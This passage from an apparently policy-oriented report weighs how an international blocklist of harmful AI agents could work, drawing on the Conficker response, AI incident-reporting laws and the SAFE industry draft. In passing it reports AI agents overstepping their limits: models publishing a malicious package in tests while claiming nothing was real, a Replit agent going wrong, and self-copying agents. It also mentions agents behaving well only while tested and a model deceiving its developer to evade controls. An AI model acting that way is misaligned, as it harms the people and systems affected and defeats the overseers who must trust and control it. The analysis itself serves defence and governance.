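The proposal would also have companies agree in their contracts that a revocation counts as notice once the system has recorded it. They would keep a permanent record of when each revocation reached each partner, and agree who pays for deals made between a revocation and its arrival. A supplier who went ahead after a failed check would find it hard to argue that it had reasonably relied on the agent. This would probably not work for a public blocklist, because the supplier may never have agreed to check it.

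A wrongly listed agent may be unable to arrange deliveries its company has already promised, and the customer may not care whose mistake it was. For cases where a complete stop would be costly, the proposal includes narrowing an agent's authority instead of cancelling it. A list could do the same by letting a suspected purchasing agent complete existing orders but not place new ones, though this would be dangerous if the agent were already stealing money.

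### Safeguards and the time they take

Some safeguards against wrong listings delay the block, while others only affect what happens after it. The tallyfetch times in this table come from the earlier invented example.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Delay before a harmful agent is blocked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded listing (a warning or slower service first) | Damage from weak evidence | None for the warning, 30 minutes or more for a full block | A warning can also drive customers away |
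| Automatic expiry | Forgotten entries | None at first | An attacker can wait for the entry to end |
| Notice to the owner | Time before the owner can object | None if the notice goes out with the entry | Tells an attacker to change identity |
| Fast appeal | Length of a wrong block | None | Attackers can appeal too |
| Public log | Secret or altered decisions | Seconds | May reveal how the operator detects attacks |
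| Confirmation by a second organisation | One person's mistake or bias | About 30 minutes for tallyfetch | Both may rely on the same bad evidence |

Expiry, notice after a listing, appeals and logs add almost nothing to the reaction time, so an operator has little excuse for omitting them. Notice before a listing gives an attacker time to move, so an operator could reserve it for non-urgent cases, such as a proposal to list a whole provider.

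Appeals have often been slow. In a 2009 discussion on the NANOG mailing list for network operators, a defender of AHBL said that it removed addresses within 12 to 24 hours if an automatic retest found them clean, and took longer if a person had to review the case. A critic complained about two-week waits. Some people have also complained that SORBS charged for removal. A Proofpoint employee replied on NANOG that removal was free and that most cases could be resolved automatically or through a support request. An automatic retest can show whether a mail server still relays strangers' messages, but an AI agent can behave well just for the test.

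AHBL's defender also said that its original idea was that the longer an address had been on the list, the longer it would stay there. The rule would punish providers that had ignored spam for a year, but also innocent owners who hadn't noticed the listing. An operator that wants to deter bad hosts would do better to consider how many warnings the host ignored.

Whether to require confirmation by a second organisation is the hardest choice because it delays correct listings as well as wrong ones. If installations of tallyfetch 2.4.1 had continued at the pace of the first hour, about 67 a minute, a 30-minute check would have let the attacker reach roughly 2,000 more agents. For a single harmful file that few people would miss, the operator should probably publish the listing first and ask for confirmation afterwards.

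For the model version used by 5,000 companies, it is usually better to wait for a second organisation to check the decision before listing. Suppose one in 50 of the operator's first decisions is wrong, a wrong one costs $60 million, and the second organisation would catch nine out of ten mistakes. The check then saves an average of $1.08 million per listing, so waiting half an hour for it is worthwhile unless the model's agents are doing more than about $2.2 million of harm an hour. These figures are invented, but the operator could make the same comparison with real ones and set the rule in advance, to avoid arguing about it during an attack.

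## International rules, reporting duties and proposed bodies

An international blocklist works only if companies and governments in other countries act on its entries. The best example of such cooperation is the 2009 campaign against the Conficker worm. Governments have since begun to require AI companies to report some incidents, but no law requires anyone in another country to refuse a listed agent.

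### A disease-control centre for the internet

In the 2002 paper that measured Code Red's growth, Staniford and colleagues also proposed a "Cyber-Center for Disease Control", named after the US public health agency. It would have six roles:

1. Identify outbreaks, using automatic sensors and reporting channels that an attacker can't easily knock out.
2. Analyse each new worm, with experts on call, a laboratory of test machines and an archive of older worms.
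3. Fight infections, by sending out signatures that programs across the internet would use to stop or isolate the worm.
4. Anticipate new routes of infection, by tracking which applications are becoming popular.
5. Build detectors for those routes before anyone attacks them.
6. Make future software harder to attack, through research and by checking applications against a standard.

The third role is to maintain a shared blocklist, using entries supplied by the first two. In 2002, experts identified new worms mainly by discussing them on a few mailing lists, which took hours. Staniford and colleagues doubted that people could communicate quickly enough to stop the fastest worms, so they also wanted automatic detection.

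They asked who would control the programs that enforced the signatures, who would have to host them, and who would be liable for damage they did by mistake, but left the answers to others. They also expected the centre to be only partly open, because if it published everything, attackers could follow the analysis and some companies would refuse to share data. Being partly open would mean staff had to check what came in and went out, probably by hand, which would slow everything down.

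Staniford and colleagues thought a national centre would be simpler to manage and hold to account, but an international one would always have somebody awake. If a worm appeared in the middle of the American night, experts in Europe or Asia would probably study it first. They concluded that national centres would at least need strong links with each other.

### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker's opponents had no such centre when the worm began to infect Windows computers in November 2008. It reached millions of them. Every infected machine calculated the same list of 250 domain names each day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could calculate the same list, register one of the names and leave new instructions there. Researchers worked out the calculation too, so they could register or block each day's names before the author did.

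At first one security company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that the company asked the domain-name body ICANN for help with the cost on 28 January 2009. The operators of the largest domains, such as .com and .org, met ICANN on 3 February and agreed to block the names themselves. By 12 February, the volunteers who became the Conficker Working Group had registered every name for the next ten days.

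Conficker's author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over about 110 top-level domains, most of them country domains such as India's .in. The Conficker Working Group had less than three weeks to organise over 100 countries, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. The vast majority of the country registries cooperated, and on 1 April all the names were blocked.

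The registries that hesitated mostly had legal reasons. Some wanted a court order before they would block a name somebody had already registered, and a few said complying would break their country's rules. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Piscitello points out that when a new list comes out every day, even a one-day wait for a court order can delay the response.

Each infected machine tried 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so a single missed name would let the author reach 1% of the machines that day, or 10,000 out of a million. If one country had refused to block its share, the author could have registered ten names there and reached almost 10% of the machines in a day. Under the earlier version, the group had already failed to register two names, on 10 and 17 March, because of human error. More machines then picked up the author's update, and about a million eventually did.

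The group later automated these checks. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes how the group sent 110 operators a monthly list of names for the next several months. Software then checked that each name was blocked before its date and alerted the group if it was not. People running an agent blocklist would rarely have this much warning, because nobody can calculate which agent will cause harm next month.

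The worm's random names sometimes matched real websites, including one owned by Southwest Airlines that millions of infected machines were due to contact on 13 March. The airline fixed the problem the day after a security firm pointed it out. The Rendon Group found very few cases in which the group fighting the worm took down a legitimate site, and it returned those sites quickly. The error rate was probably low because most of the names were meaningless strings that nobody used, whereas a blocklist of agents would mostly contain products with owners and customers.

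China's part in the campaign is encouraging for an international list because it shows that rival countries were willing to enforce the same list, even though they would not pool what they learned from it. The group had expected difficulty, but the Chinese authorities agreed to block the .cn names soon after a public holiday ended. Some analysts thought the authorities also took over names that already had owners, without checking who the owners were. China kept the data about the infected machines that contacted its blocked names, and attempts to share it with the United States caused conflict.

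Conficker's author got around the block on domain names within a week. On 8 April 2009, infected machines began passing a new version directly to each other. In October, about seven million machines still carried some version of Conficker. The Conficker Working Group considered its inability to clean them its biggest failure, although it did keep the author from using most of them.

Piscitello concluded that blocklists kept by domain registries do not scale, because the malware's author could multiply the domain names 200-fold by changing a program, while the defenders had to recruit a hundred more organisations. Relying on volunteers was also hard to scale. Many members of the defenders' group worked nights and weekends, and its main mailing list grew to at least 300 people, so some members worried that the malware's author was reading it. The group's core members later recommended hiring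 two or three staff to manage the volunteers.

The registries were no better prepared. Speakers at a later session for country registries said in slides published by ICANN that they had lacked an established way to reach each other, a mechanism for blocking names and a policy on when to do it. ICANN has since created a fast procedure for registries to ask to be excused from their contracts while they respond to a threat. A blocklist for AI agents would need the same kind of agreement with cloud companies, whose contracts may forbid them to cut off a customer at an outsider's request.

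### Who must report, to whom and by when

Conficker's opponents shared information because they wanted to. Lawmakers have begun to require it from AI companies, although they disagree about what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that did harm and near misses, and notes that no agreed definition had emerged by July 2025. The main rules in the European Union and the United States are these:

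| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed it and provide the most powerful models | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
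| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The 15-day reporting deadline in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. Like the health rules that give governments 24 hours after an assessment, it doesn't cover the time before the clock starts. The company can send an incomplete report first, and must then investigate. Until it has told the authority, it must not change the system in a way that would hide the cause, so it could stop a harmful agent at once but should not wipe its memory.

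Article 73 also requires the authority to take suitable measures within seven days of the report and to tell the European Commission immediately. Under the EU's product rules, those measures can include ordering a product off the market, which is the closest thing in the table to a power to block. In the slowest case, the measures would come 22 days after the company noticed the problem.

The reporting duty in Article 73 seems to be in force already, but it is hard to say who has to obey it until the Act's test for high-risk systems applies. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force since then. But an amending law took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the main rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit checks, to 2 December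 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the test for whether a system is high-risk. Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so the delay does not seem to cover it.

The Commission also missed the law's 2 August 2025 deadline for guidance on Article 73. It published a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but there appears to be no final version.

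Article 55 of the Act separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The amending law did not delay this duty. The code of practice sets the deadlines in the table. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but Article 55 binds them either way. The Commission's reporting form, adopted on 4 November 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert, follows the code. Under the code, a report identifies the model involved and the chain of events. Such a report could support a version listing but would often lack the addresses and accounts needed for an instance listing.

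SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. It would probably not cover the theft of thousands of passwords by tallyfetch 2.4.1, or many of the cases in the incident databases. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

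Information reported under these laws would not easily reach a list operator abroad. California's law lets officials share reports with the state's own agencies and the federal government, but does not mention other countries. It also exempts the reports from public-records requests. If a Californian company's agent broke into a hospital's computers in Brazil and somebody was hurt, the company would have 15 days to report it to California, but the law would not require anyone to notify Brazil.

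The deadlines are also long compared with how quickly agents might spread. A population of self-copying agents that doubled every 39 hours, as in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, would grow about 3.6-fold in New York's 72 hours, 8-fold in the code's five days and 600-fold in 15 days, if it didn't run out of machines. Reports that arrive so late can help investigators find a pattern and expose a company that hid something. The operator of a list that has to work within hours would need reports from the victims.

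### The SAFE draft

The technology industry's own proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), has shorter deadlines. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes more than 100 organisations, published the draft on 4 August 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped the Linux Foundation write it.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

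- enters or exploits somebody else's system without permission,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report some near misses and keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its credentials, the tools it used and the record of what it did. A company could not excuse itself by saying that its agent believed it was in a simulation. This rule would have covered the Claude tests in which the model published a malicious package while writing that nothing was real.

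Under the draft, a member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if there had been a credible exposure of their data. It would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where legal and security limits allow, and report on its repairs within 90 days. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

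A deadline of four business days can mean six calendar days if a weekend falls in between. If Hugging Face had detected the break-in on Tuesday 14 July, its report would have been due on Monday 20 July, the day it and OpenAI worked out for themselves that they were probably investigating the same incident. An earlier report could have helped, but only if SAFE's staff had passed the identifiers on to OpenAI, which does not belong to the alliance. Anthropic does not belong to it either, and Cybersecurity Dive calls these the two companies with the most influence over AI.

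SAFE's staff would look for failures that recur across companies, share the lessons and recommend controls. According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE might also publish detection rules and policies that software can read. It would not block agents itself. A blocklist operator could use its rules and policies, but they would describe kinds of behaviour more often than particular agents.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks companies should share information about how AI agents behave. He told Infosecurity Magazine, in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that when a model uses access it should not have had, there is no patch to issue, no vulnerability to assign a number to and often no signature to match. He expects the most useful reports to be of near misses, which companies otherwise never publish. These problems apply to a blocklist of agents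 that go wrong by themselves, as the Replit agent did, but much less to one of poisoned packages, which have a name, a version and a hash.

The draft's weakest point may be that it gives reporting companies no legal protection. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the proposal is modelled on the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for American aviation. If pilots report an unintentional breach of the rules to that system within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licences for it. A company's report to SAFE, however, could be used against it in court. Another Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but they had not yet had to report anything.

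SAFE still seems to be a draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments in early September 2026, and it does not appear to have launched by early December.

### Steps between governments

Governments have started to discuss AI incidents with each other, but so far they have agreed on little that a list operator could use. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Some US documents now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not necessarily limit it to future systems. It is not publicly clear which incidents either side would report, or how quickly.

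The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese side said AI should always stay under human control. A channel could still be useful without a wider agreement. If agents run by an American company attacked a Chinese hospital, an official in Beijing would have somebody to call, which Hugging Face did not have in July. Whoever took the call would have to persuade the company to stop the agents.

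On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, adopt an agreement called the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure of incidents would be the most relevant to a blocklist, but the compact is only a proposal.

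The EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to happen again (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter, three civil-society groups asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The groups also want the EU to be able to verify what AI companies report, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own statements.

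The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as early as that month. Since August, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market. But it has not used this power against either company, and some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research puts the tests that went wrong out of its reach, The Next Web reported in October.

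The OECD is developing a common format for incident reports, which several countries would need before they could combine their records. OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* reports that two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, are considering building on it. The European Commission (2025) wrote in its draft guidance that it would follow the OECD's framework wherever possible. The format lacks information that security staff need, which could discourage them from adopting it. If it gained fields for file hashes, accounts and addresses, a list operator could turn a report into a blocklist entry without anyone retyping it.

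Nine countries and the EU founded an international network of government institutes that test AI models in 2024. Its members run joint tests and compare their methods. China is not a member. The institutes have the expertise to check a difficult report. In August 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. But the network was not set up to answer urgent reports at night, and it has no power over cloud companies.

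### Nobody can shut an agent down everywhere

As of 2026, no law or published design lets one party enforce a shutdown across organisations. Model hosts, cloud providers, registries and credential issuers can each cut off only the part they control. Even in the gateway experiment, where one team ran every machine, four gateways kept accepting a revoked agent.

Suppose an agent owned by a French company uses a model hosted in the United States, runs on machines rented in Singapore and logs in to customers' systems in Brazil. If a Brazilian customer reports the agent, the French owner can stop it fastest. If the owner doesn't answer, the Brazilian authorities can order local companies to block the agent but can't order the American host to close the account. A French court might order the owner to act, but probably not on the same day.

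For an international body's order to work, either governments would have to give it legal force in their own countries or companies would have to accept it by contract. Contracts would be quicker to arrange, because agreements with a few large companies would cover many agents, though not those running on hijacked computers.

### Three ways to run a list

A shared list could take at least three forms, none of which exists yet for agents:

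- In an industry exchange, companies pool reports and agree to act on the entries. The Conficker group worked roughly like this, and SAFE could supply some of the evidence.
- A treaty body would be an international organisation whose members let it decide which agents to list. Canada's proposed board might grow into one, though its supporters have mainly discussed safety rules.
- With linked national lists, each country runs its own list and its operator decides which foreign entries to copy. Staniford and colleagues imagined something similar for national centres.

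The EU's system for dangerous products resembles the third form. When a national authority finds a dangerous toy or charger, it sends an alert through the rapid-alert system, and other countries check whether the product is on sale there. Article 73 connects AI incidents to the same system. This process takes days because inspectors have to look in shops, but software could pass on a blocklist entry in seconds.

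An industry exchange could be the fastest, since the people who detect a harmful agent often work for the companies that can block it. A treaty body would probably be the slowest. Suppose it has 15 member governments, each with an independent 60% chance of approving an urgent request within an hour. If a listing needs ten approvals, the body would get them within the hour only 40% of the time. If it needs three, the body would almost always get them in time, but any three allied governments could then list whatever they chose.

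Linked lists could be nearly as fast as an exchange if national operators agreed in advance to copy narrow entries automatically. In the tallyfetch example, a German operator would publish the hash of version 2.4.1 at 10:15, and the Brazilian operator's software would copy it within a minute. A Brazilian analyst would review entries for a whole cloud provider or model version before they were copied, because those could do the most damage if they were wrong.

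Governments often won't reveal how they learned about an attack, and companies hide details that could embarrass them or help a competitor. A treaty body would have to decide on evidence that its members might refuse to show each other. The Conficker group, by contrast, shared information widely and then worried about who was receiving it. Linked lists require the least sharing, because an operator can check secret evidence at home and send other countries only the identifier, the reason and a level of confidence. But its partners must then trust the operator, since they can't tell whether an entry is based on a secret source or a guess.

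Members of the Conficker group quarrelled over who was taking credit in the press, but they kept cooperating to block domain names. An agent exchange would be harder to hold together, because members would be asked to cut off each other's products. In many countries, competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to refuse business with another company, so the exchange would need clear rules and probably a regulator's approval. Rivalry between states would affect a treaty body most, because every listing could become a diplomatic dispute. Conficker suggests that China and the United States can enforce the same entries when neither loses by it. Neither would lose by blocking a harmful package like tallyfetch 2.4.1, but blocking a popular Chinese or American model would hurt one of them.

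A country could misuse a blocklist against a foreign competitor. Its security ministry might list the company's purchasing agents for spying and say that the evidence is secret. With linked lists, the country's own enforcement points would refuse the agents, which the government could have ordered by law anyway. Operators elsewhere would see who made the entry and that it came without evidence, and could leave it out of their own lists. A treaty body would be a more tempting target, since a false entry there would take effect in every member country at once. Requiring agreement from at least one government that isn't an ally of the accuser would make this harder, but it would also let a state protect its own harmful agents by asking its allies to refuse.

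In an industry exchange, a government could press companies on its territory to submit a blocklist entry on its behalf, and the other members might not know that a state was behind it. Recording who first asked for each entry would help, though a company under a secrecy order could not disclose the government's role.

| | Industry exchange | Treaty body | Linked national lists |
|---|---|---|---|
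| Speed | Minutes to hours, if members have agreed beforehand | Hours to weeks for a vote | Minutes for narrow entries, hours for broad ones |
| Secrecy | Companies hold back what embarrasses them | Members may refuse to show evidence | Evidence can stay at home |
| Rivalry | Major companies may stay out | Disputes can block decisions | Rivals can share some entries and reject others |
| A state lists a competitor's agents | Possible through pressure on local companies | Takes effect in every member country | Mostly limited to that state |
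| Power to enforce | Members' own systems | Only what governments put into national law | National law, where it exists |

Linked national lists do best on most of these tests, mainly because a mistake or abuse in one country doesn't automatically spread to the others. They also require the least from governments, which would not have to accept a foreign body's decision. Companies could still pool their evidence through an exchange like SAFE, and governments could use a treaty or the Manchester Compact to agree on the entry format, the standard of evidence and an appeals process.

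National blocklists would leave gaps, since many countries have no body that could run one. Those countries could copy a neighbour's list, but would then depend on that neighbour's judgement. Even countries with an operator would need someone who can be reached at any hour and has the authority to act. During the Conficker response, ICANN discovered that some of its contact details for registries were wrong, or led to people who could not make the decision. Operators of an agent blocklist would have to keep their contacts up to date and test them regularly, perhaps by sending a harmless trial entry every month and timing how long each country took to act on it.
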